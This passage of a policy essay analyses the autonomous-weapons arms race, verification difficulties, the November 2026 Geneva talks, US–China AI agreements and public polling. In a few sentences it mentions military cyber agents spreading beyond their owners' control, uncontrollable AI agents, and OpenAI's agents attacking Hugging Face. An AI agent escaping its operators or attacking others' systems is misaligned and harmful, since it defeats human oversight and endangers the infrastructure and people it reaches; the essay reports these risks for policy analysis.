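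Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the race tends to be more dangerous when there are more teams and when teams know more about who is ahead. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety to give up. This finding is compatible with the missile gap, in which ignorance encouraged the build-up, because the Americans believed they were falling behind rather than merely being uncertain. In the model, that belief is what makes a team take risks.

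In the model, the race has one prize and a clear finish, and a disaster harms everyone. That might describe a race to superhuman AI, but it fits drones badly, because the race for better drones has no finish and a malfunctioning drone mostly harms people nearby. The model also treats being safer as always meaning going slower, whereas making a drone more reliable can make it more useful.

A simpler illustration covers a wider range of weapons. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. A country that races alone gains *G*, and the country it leaves behind loses *L*. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each country that races also adds a danger *D* for both, such as accidents or escalation. The table gives the results for the United States, using invented numbers. The rival's results are the same with the roles swapped.

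| Situation | *G* | *L* | *D* | Both hold back | US races alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −5 | −2 |
| Racing only out of fear | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −4 |
| Very dangerous technology | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | −2 | −9 | −10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −2 instead of −5 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get −2, although both would get 0 if they both held back. Restraint by one country alone would be a mistake here, but an enforceable agreement would help both.

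When countries race only out of fear, each would rather hold back if the other did, because racing alone gives −1 and mutual restraint gives 0. But a country that expects its rival to race will race too, because it gets −4 if both race and −6 if only the rival does. Mistaken beliefs are especially harmful here, since a false report that the rival has started can set off a race that neither wanted.

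If a technology is very dangerous, the United States should hold back even if its rival races. The rival's recklessness would harm the United States badly, but joining the race would make things worse. People who think superhuman AI would probably escape control believe this reasoning applies to the race to build it, so they can accept that China won't stop and still deny that the United States should continue.

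Racing is worthwhile when the added danger, *D*, is smaller than what racing would gain if the rival holds back, *G*, or the loss it would prevent if the rival races, *L*. The premise that falling behind is worse than racing therefore assumes that *L* is greater than *D*, which may be true of some systems and not others. *L* is probably much larger for software that guides a drone to a vehicle its pilot has chosen, but *D* might be larger for a military cyber agent that could spread beyond its owners' reach.

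The NSCAI recommended that the nuclear powers promise never to let AI authorise a launch, and called this a response to a "classic prisoner's dilemma", which seems to be the wrong label. It explained that countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others weren't building them. In a true prisoner's dilemma, that confidence would make no difference, because each country would still do better by building one. The commission was describing a race driven by fear, which is more hopeful because reassurance can stop it. However, the commission added that some leaders might automate launches for another reason, such as distrust of their own officers.

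Countries also rarely have to choose between racing and stopping. A country that tests a weapon before fielding it may reduce *D* a good deal while hardly increasing the risk of *L*. The table can't show this because it allows only two choices, as does much of the public argument.

### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the military to plan the destruction of its stocks and confined research to defence. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but does not provide for inspections.

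The Soviet Union then expanded its programme in secret. From the early 1970s it built a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 residents, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

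This strongly supports the view that a rival may not hold back, even after signing a treaty. American restraint did not persuade the Soviets to stop, partly because many of them didn't believe it was real. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. The NSCAI warned that Chinese and Russian commitments on autonomous weapons would probably be "empty ones", and the Soviet programme is a precedent for that.

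Yet the United States was far behind the Soviet Union in biological weapons for about 20 years, and nobody has shown that it lost any military or diplomatic contest as a result. Its nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet biological attack. Nixon's advisers had also concluded that germs were unreliable on a battlefield, since they act slowly and can spread to the army that releases them. In the table's terms, *L* was small for the United States. *D* was considerable, since anthrax that leaked from a Soviet military facility in 1979 killed residents of Sverdlovsk.

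Renouncing biological weapons may also have had benefits that are hard to measure. These weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, so a rich nuclear power had good reason not to teach other countries how to make them. Small attack drones are also cheap, and the United States might regret perfecting one that any militia could copy.

But the biological weapons precedent doesn't show that the United States could safely give up autonomous weapons. Armies had rarely used biological weapons in modern war, whereas they use drones every day. Nobody would believe a threat to answer a drone attack on a supply column with a nuclear strike, so nuclear weapons would not deter such attacks and the United States would need another way to deal with them.

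The United States can use jammers, interceptors and drones with human pilots to do part of the work of weapons that choose their own targets. But there is no good substitute for a defence that fires by itself when dozens of missiles arrive at once, and giving up that defence because a rival had promised to do the same would be reckless.

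## Limits agreed between rivals

People who argue that restraint would leave the United States behind assume that its rivals would not restrain themselves too. Supporters of restraint reply that if China and Russia accepted the same limit, none of the three countries would gain on the others and all would avoid some of the danger.

A rule that applies equally to two armies can still weaken one more than the other. Ukraine has about a quarter of Russia's population and is short of drone pilots. If both armies had to keep a pilot for every drone, the rule would weaken Ukraine more, even if both obeyed it. An agreement also has to include every rival that matters. A limit that bound only the United States and China would let Russia get ahead of both.

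### What an agreement needs

To last, an agreement needs a line that both sides can recognise, a benefit to each of them, and a way to detect cheating.

Diplomats in Geneva have spent years negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts known as the GGE on LAWS, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A ban can't rest on that description, because it covers a gun that defends a ship against missiles as well as a drone that hunts people. The draft therefore also proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported in March 2026. Governments interpret such phrases differently. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that they create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct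 human control. Two countries could therefore sign the same text and then accuse each other of breaking it.

An agreement to limit autonomous weapons has to benefit the countries that would give something up. A state without these weapons loses little by voting to ban them, but a state whose army relies on them will want something in return, such as fewer accidents or an equal sacrifice by its rival.

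Imperfect detection can be enough to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that races alone gets 2, and each gets −2 if both race. Suppose one country cheats, and the other discovers it in time with probability *q* and then races too. Cheating is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 2 − 4*q* on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 0, so cheating has no advantage once *q* reaches one half. But a country that fails to notice the other's cheating gets −5, so it may want a much higher chance of detection before it signs.

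### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Arms control has mostly relied on measuring objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts from either side could check the reading against the same physics.

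Inspectors cannot tell whether a weapon is autonomous by examining its hardware. A drone that finds vehicles, shows them to an operator and attacks when he presses a button could have the same camera, chip, motors and explosive as one that attacks without approval. The difference may be one condition in the software, which lets the drone strike only if the target matches and the operator has approved. If an engineer removes the need for approval, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. An army could send that change to thousands of drones overnight and undo it before an inspection.

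Inspectors could ask to read the software, but an army would have good reason to refuse, since a rival could use the code to learn how to deceive its drones. If the army agreed, the inspectors would still have to confirm that every drone ran the code they had read and kept running it after they left. Machine learning makes verification harder because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, researchers can't yet explain a neural network's workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

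Cheating is also hard to detect in battle. An observer can see a drone hit a truck but not whether a person approved the strike. A strike deep inside a jammed area looks suspicious, but the operator may have marked the truck before losing the link. Armies could keep sealed electronic records of each approval and open them to investigators after a disputed attack. These records would help an honest army clear its name, but an army that wanted to cheat could have software give the approvals or leave some drones out of the records.

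A country could also break an agreement very quickly. Secretly breaking a missile treaty meant building the missiles, which took years and gave rivals a chance to find out. A country with a large fleet of drones that need human approval to attack could make them autonomous within hours. This speed makes an agreement less reassuring but also reduces the harm from being cheated, because a country that had kept the agreement could change its own drones almost as fast if it had already written and tested the software. A treaty that allowed research and testing but banned use would therefore be safer to join than a total ban, though harder to check.

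### Limits that need less checking

Some limits work even if nobody knows whether a person or a machine decided to fire. For example, two navies could agree to keep armed drones at least ten kilometres from each other's crewed ships, and either could check this with radar. They could also limit the number of large uncrewed ships, which satellites can count.

A ban on particular uses is harder to check than a limit on distance but easier than a ban on autonomy in general. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). A tank is military by nature, whereas a bridge becomes a target only because of how an army uses it. If an autonomous weapon destroyed a bridge, everyone could see what it had hit.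 Investigators would still have to prove that no person chose the bridge, but they wouldn't have to argue about whether the level of human judgment was appropriate.

Other limits are easier to trust because breaking them brings little gain. A country that skips agreed tests mostly endangers its own troops. Most governments don't want a machine to launch their nuclear weapons, so they may keep a promise not to allow it even without inspectors, though a state that fears a surprise attack might not. A hotline for incidents doesn't require either side to reveal how its weapons work. Fujimoto and Benz call these confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed reductions. They think it may be too early for full arms control, because governments are still deciding what they want from military AI.

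These measures leave most autonomous weapons legal. They might prevent a battle that neither government wanted, but they offer little to someone who objects to a machine choosing whom to kill.

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

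On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to its chair's statement in a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group did not decide whether the text's elements should become binding law.

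In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported.

The review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November with several proposals. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate for these negotiations, and the ICRC also wanted binding rules drafted within a year. The United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026).

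Russia did the most to obstruct the conference. It objected to letting the European Union and civil society groups take part as observers, which stopped the parties from adopting an agenda on the first day. Much of the week's work then took place in informal, closed meetings. Late in the week, the news agency AFP saw a draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol". According to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, the protocol would mainly have set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and rules could have been added later. An anonymous diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. The American vote in October and the proposal for optional guidelines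 make Meyer's account more convincing.

The parties reached a compromise at about 4.30 a.m. on 21 November. Government experts have two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, A News reported. The parties chose the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, said the talks would clarify which weapons the law of war already allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

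The parties therefore still have to settle most of what would make an agreement useful: whether it is legally binding, which weapons it bans, how much human control it requires over the rest, and whether anyone verifies compliance. If the experts only restate existing law, no army will have to give up a weapon it could lawfully use today, and there will be little to verify.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. This is surprising because few countries depend more on drones. Ukraine may have wanted to please its allies, or expected Russia to block the protocol anyway. But its government evidently did not think that every binding rule would be a military disaster.

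### What the United States and China have promised

Declarations are much easier to agree on than treaties, but even they have lost support. In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible military AI. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that 35 countries endorsed the final document, compared with about 60 at each of the previous two summits. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 document. Hiebert adds in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that 85 countries took part in the 2026 summit and that China had endorsed the 2023 declaration but not the 2024 one.

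These declarations are unenforceable and mostly contain promises that responsible armies already make, such as obeying the laws of war. Signing would have cut American military power very little, if at all. Horowitz and Kahn blame the weak support mainly on worsening relations between governments, especially between the United States and Europe. The refusal is therefore better evidence about American diplomacy than about how much military power the Pentagon thought it would lose.

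The United States and China have made more progress in private. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in 2024, after a year of diplomacy, that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check the other's command system, but neither gave up anything it was known to want. The agreement does not cover the advice that leads to the final decision. CNAS wants military experts from both countries to work out what the promise means in practice.

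The United States and China resumed general talks about AI in 2026. Beijing confirmed in May that it would hold a formal dialogue, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. An agreement on either subject would not require either military to limit its own weapons.

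The channel still needs rules. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. The channel could help if a military cyber agent escaped, but only if the country that lost it admitted owning it. A government that had secretly planted the agent in the other country's power grid would be reluctant to admit that.

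The talks began to cover some military matters in November. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi, who had just met in Shenzhen, had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and does not mention AI, according to Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026).

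Even if Bessent reported the promise exactly, it would rule out very little. A general could order ten thousand autonomous drones to attack without breaking it, because a human would be involved in launching the operation. A small clash between drones at sea might not count as a major operation, although it could lead to one. The promise would forbid a system that began a war by itself, which neither government has said it wants. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

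CNAS makes a more practical proposal, that the two militaries discuss in advance what each will do if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or an autonomous ship from one country collides with one from the other. They wouldn't have to inspect each other's software. An officer who knew that the other side treated collisions as accidents would have less reason to shoot. CNAS accepts that China has a poor record of keeping such agreements and cites a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. This would be less of a problem for a collision procedure, because each navy would quickly find out whether the other was following it.

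### Lasers and landmines

In 1995 the parties to the Geneva convention adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to depend on them. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the US Army had been developing another. The United States, China and Russia all joined the protocol, and no army is known to have made wide use of such lasers since.

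The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections and bans only weapons designed to blind. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, and some of these can damage eyes by accident. An arms agreement can therefore hold without verification, even when a permitted device could do what the agreement forbids. This one probably held because armies gave up so little. Soldiers can stop an enemy by shooting him, and few commanders thought blinding him was worth the disgust it would cause.

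Antipersonnel landmines were cheap, common and useful when campaigners set out to ban them. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on mines in 1996 but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined and destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

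The treaty has come under strain since Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. ThePrint attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. For nearly three decades, many countries gave up a useful weapon without apparent harm, but those that felt most threatened by Russia decided that doing so had become too dangerous. The treaty covered their allies without binding Russia, the rival whose restraint mattered most to them.

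Autonomous weapons fall between these two cases. Armies already depend on automatic missile defence, so a ban on that would meet even more resistance than the landmine treaty did. Drones that hunt people without an operator are closer to blinding lasers, because most people find them repellent and armies have not yet fielded them widely. But soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so an army that gave up autonomous drones would lose much more than one that gave up the lasers. The longer a ban is delayed, the more armies will probably have to give up to accept it.

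### A rehearsal for governing general AI?

Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, has another reason to want an agreement. In the 2020 post that estimated the cost of killing people with drones, he argued that governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing AI with general human-level abilities. In both cases, countries may race because they fear coming second, developers may find it easier to make a system effective than to make it behave well, and competing systems may interact in ways nobody predicts. Bodies that discuss civilian AI usually leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so diplomats get no practice with the disputes over national power that would dominate a race to general AI. Aguirre expected autonomous weapons to be the easiest place to start because the public disliked them and no strong lobby wanted them.

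Several critics replied to his post. One thought it quite likely that a company would build the first very powerful AI for science or business, in which case a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. This critic also doubted that anyone could draw a useful line around autonomous weapons, since a human in the loop might approve everything. Another worried that a badly designed treaty would make governments and companies less willing to trust its supporters when they proposed rules for more dangerous AI. Aguirre answered that one agreement tends to make the next one easier, and that a line may be worth drawing even if it is hard to draw. He said experts had produced plenty of good ideas once they met to work on the problem.

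The critics have been largely right that a line would be hard to agree on. Experts from 128 countries eventually agreed on a text, which supports Aguirre's faith in bringing them together, but it took them more than a decade, and they still interpret human control in different ways. Aguirre's belief that this would be an easy case looks weaker than it did in 2020. Ukraine has shown how useful drones are, American companies now sell autonomous systems, and the Pentagon is planning a dedicated command for them.

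The talks between the United States and China also cast some doubt on the idea of a rehearsal. About two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the two governments agreed on a channel for incidents with AI agents, without needing a treaty on autonomous weapons first. Both feared the same kind of accident, and neither had to give up a capability. But such a channel is very different from a limit on building general AI, which would again require the leading countries to sacrifice something they value.

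Practice at inspecting drones might not help much either. Drone autonomy can run on a cheap chip in a soldier's backpack, whereas companies train the largest AI models on expensive chips that inspectors could count, in huge data centres visible to satellites. A treaty on very large training runs might therefore be easier to verify than one on autonomous weapons, although Fujimoto and Benz note that AI advances also come from small laboratories and computing clusters.

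Aguirre's argument is stronger if the practice is in diplomacy. The Geneva talks have shown that a large majority achieves little when every party has a veto and the countries with the technology object. In November 2023, 164 states supported the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). In October 2026, 163 supported a later resolution that asked for more. A lack of majority support was clearly not what held up a treaty in those three years.

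Countries can also extend the talks to prevent an agreement. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, suspected in 2023 that some countries wanted the three-year mandate to keep the subject away from the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The coalition wants a ban and has reason to suspect delay, but the new two-year mandate would also keep the subject away from the Assembly. Some observers and former military officers now say governments should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

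A treaty made that way could be much stricter, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, and China might too. It could still slow the spread of autonomous weapons if enough drone-making countries joined and agreed not to export autonomous drones. It would not address the American worry about falling behind China, because only an agreement that includes China can do that.

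## Whether public alarm about AI weapons is desirable

Campaigners for a treaty hope public pressure will sway the governments that have blocked one. Their critics think the public fears the wrong thing, or that its fear will restrain only the countries where voters can influence policy. Both sides use "alarm" to mean three different things.

Informed concern is worry based on a roughly correct idea of what a weapon does and how it can go wrong. Fear of a vivid image is a reaction to something like the red-eyed metal skeleton in the *Terminator* films. Organized pressure is a coordinated demand for a particular rule, like the one made by members of Stop Killer Robots.

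People can fear AI weapons, understand them, or support rules on them without doing the other two. An officer may know exactly how an automatic air-defence battery fails and have no wish to campaign, while someone whose only knowledge of AI weapons comes from a frightening film may sign a petition for a sensible rule. So a rule can be good even if its supporters misunderstand the weapon or were moved by exaggerated fear.

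### The Slaughterbots film

Campaigners released the short film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, during United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons. In the film, armies build tiny drones that fly up to a person's head and set off an explosive charge. Terrorists soon get hold of the drones and carry out massacres around the world. Stuart Russell told Crowder (2017) that he had written a one-page outline, little of which survived, and that the Future of Life Institute had paid for the production.

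The drones in the film obey their users and kill the people those users want dead, so the film is about misuse rather than loss of control. Russell has continued to focus on misuse. Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), which draws on an interview with him, describes the danger as robots that obey the wrong human.

Paul Scharre thought the film *Slaughterbots* was very effective propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that its slick production hid leaps of logic. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found in the film and considered questionable at best. He also noted that terrorists already had access to the technology.

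Russell, Anthony Aguirre and two colleagues replied in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces a passage in which they argued that a few people could launch an essentially unlimited number of weapons that need no individual supervision. They called this an inescapable consequence of autonomy. They also pointed out that a company was already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small drone for attacking people.

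Nine years later, Scharre's four points look like this.

| Assumption Scharre found in the film | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction | Russia and Ukraine make millions of small drones a year, but use them mostly against soldiers and usually with a pilot |
| There is no effective defence | Jamming and nets stop many drones at the front, but most cities have little protection |
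| Governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Militant groups have armed commercial drones, but none is known to have used drones that choose their own victims |
| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Hamas did so in October 2023 and used small drones against Israeli observation posts, but gunmen did most of the killing |

Russell and his colleagues were right that armies would want small lethal drones in enormous numbers. The Switchblade was a poor example, since much cheaper drones took over. Scharre has so far been right about terrorists, because no group has carried out anything like the massacre in the film. The claim about unlimited numbers also leaves out the people needed to build and launch the drones.

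The closest real events to those in the film have occurred around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. In 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews had hunted civilians there for months, and it called the killings crimes against humanity. Russell's fear of what the wrong people could do with drones was therefore well founded, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered these attacks, because human pilots serving a government flew the drones.

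### Do films and slogans cause the fear?

Experiments don't support the claim, often made by opponents of a ban, that Hollywood and the phrase "killer robots" made the public hostile to autonomous weapons. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported a survey in which a majority of Americans opposed the weapons. Opposition was higher among people with military connections than in the general public, and highest among active-duty troops, who presumably know more about war than most civilians do. Respondents who read "killer robots" were no more hostile than those who read a neutral term. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had, though the phrase did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign.

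Carpenter and Kevin Young later tested the influence of science fiction more directly, as they describe in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Neither being reminded of the films first nor the label "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. People who had watched a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first, but they were a small part of the sample.

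This is decent evidence that a slogan or a passing reminder doesn't create the fear. It is weaker evidence about *Slaughterbots*, because a list of film titles is much milder than a scene in which drones hunt students through a lecture hall, and people who grew up with the *Terminator* may have absorbed its message long before any survey. The link with heavy viewing could also arise because people who distrust machines enjoy films about them.

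Public support for autonomous weapons seems to depend more on the circumstances than on the words used to describe them. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) argued that earlier surveys had asked about the weapons without giving any context. In two experiments that varied the context, Americans were more willing to support developing autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to support using them if this would protect American troops.

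Carpenter objected to this approach in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The dispute matters legally because the Martens Clause, a provision in treaties on the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists, and Human Rights Watch had claimed that public revulsion at killer robots was relevant to it. Revulsion that disappears when someone mentions a foreign threat looks less like conscience, though people also accept torture more readily in some imagined emergencies, and few lawyers would conclude from this that the ban on torture lacks public support. Horowitz's results are a better guide to politics than to public conscience, because a government that wants these weapons will say that rivals have them and that they save soldiers' lives.

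### Polls taken during the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic prompted several polls of Americans in early 2026. Two days before Hegseth's deadline, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, commissioned a poll that it published as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants Congress to require human involvement, paid for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Two pollsters published their own surveys, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

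| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 79% agree |
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | What to do about AI-controlled weapons | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research only, 13% no research |
| ARI, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | Require an operator's approval before an AI system kills | 73% yes, about 13% no |
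| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic or Hegseth | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | The military using AI to select targets | 51% oppose, 36% support |

In polls, large majorities want a person to approve killing. Support was still high in the second week of the American war with Iran, which began between the first two polls, but the questions differed too much to show a trend.

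The Quinnipiac result is in some ways the most informative, because interviewers telephoned a random sample and no advocacy group chose the wording. It also found a much closer split. The word "select" in the question could mean that software attacks by itself or that it gives an officer a list of targets, as Maven does, so some respondents may have been rejecting a practice the military already relies on. Views differed greatly by age. Adults born after 1996 were opposed by 69% to 24%, while those born before 1946 were in favour by 47% to 32%.

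Small changes in wording also produce odd results. In the ARI poll, 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to kill without a human making the final decision, yet only about 13% opposed a rule against it. The first question was phrased as a yes-or-no question but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which probably confused people.

Republicans and Democrats agreed on the principle but split over the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth. In ITIF's poll, 81% of each party said a human should make the final decision. Two weeks later, Change Research found that Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and Republicans with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The second question mentioned a cabinet member and a company's duty to national defence, so the answers reflected more than views on weapons. But organized pressure usually involves a named politician too, and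 a demand that nearly everyone supports in principle can quickly become partisan.

In late February, 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute. Their answers still have some value, since a person can hold a firm view about autonomous weapons without following Pentagon contracts, but few were likely to vote or campaign on the issue.

### What alarm might achieve

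Supporters of public alarm argue that experts alone don't persuade governments to act, and the long talks in Geneva support this claim. The landmine ban needed a mass campaign as well as expert reports.

The public has opposed autonomous weapons for years without much effect. Polls by Ipsos found 56% opposition across 23 countries in January 2017 and 61% across 26 countries in December 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reported 62% across 28 countries two years later. Stop Killer Robots commissioned that last poll, but bias on its part would not explain why the figures changed so little. Over the same years, Russia and the United States moved towards more autonomy. A few thousand Google employees who threatened to embarrass the company in 2018 had more effect, at least for a while, than these majorities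 have had.

Fear may be a poor way to produce lasting action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of human extinction have not led to sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't feel the warnings are about them. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Autonomous weapons are more concrete than extinction, but they are hardly closer to most Americans' everyday lives. A campaign that followed this advice would talk more about soldiers' families or police drones than about distant wars.

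Another argument for public alarm is that it could push governments to act early. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots said before the November conference that governments should act before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Once an army has factories, trained crews and a doctrine for a weapon, some people's careers depend on keeping it. The ban on blinding lasers shows that acting early can work.

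But people who act early have to guess what the weapons will be. If governments had written a ban in 2017 based on *Slaughterbots*, they might have outlawed software that steers a small drone into a target, and Ukraine would have had to break the treaty or lose one of its best defences. They probably would not have anticipated drones on fibre-optic cables or language models that sort targets. Early pressure therefore works best for a rule about which decisions people must make, because such a rule still makes sense when the hardware changes. The same three organizations also said that armies are reportedly already testing and deploying these weapons, so the chance to act early is partly gone.

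A large survey gives some reason to doubt that alarm about weapons would also lead people to wider questions about AI, as Aguirre hoped a treaty would do for diplomats. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale in January 2026. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

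The autonomous defence system had the least support of the six military uses of AI in every country. Objecting on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions clearly reduced support for that system but had little effect on support for the other five. After allowing for other attitudes, each extra point of objection went with a fall of only 0.01 points in support for the six uses taken together. The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society in general.

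A single survey can't show what a campaign might teach people. But disliking killer robots doesn't currently seem to make people suspicious of software that recommends targets, and that software already affects far more attacks than killer robots do.

### Does it distract from capable software?

If loss of control comes mainly from general-purpose models, the obvious objection to public alarm about AI weapons is that it draws attention to the wrong systems. A voter who pictures an armed robot may feel safe once a treaty bans it, even while a company trains a general-purpose model that needs only an internet connection to do harm.

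Critics have long made a similar complaint about talk of existential risk, which they say distracts people from the harms AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways this is supposed to happen. According to the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, turns public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

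For each effect, one can ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it draws attention away from anything. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. More money could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk isn't a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but a critic would still need evidence that the talk caused these effects.

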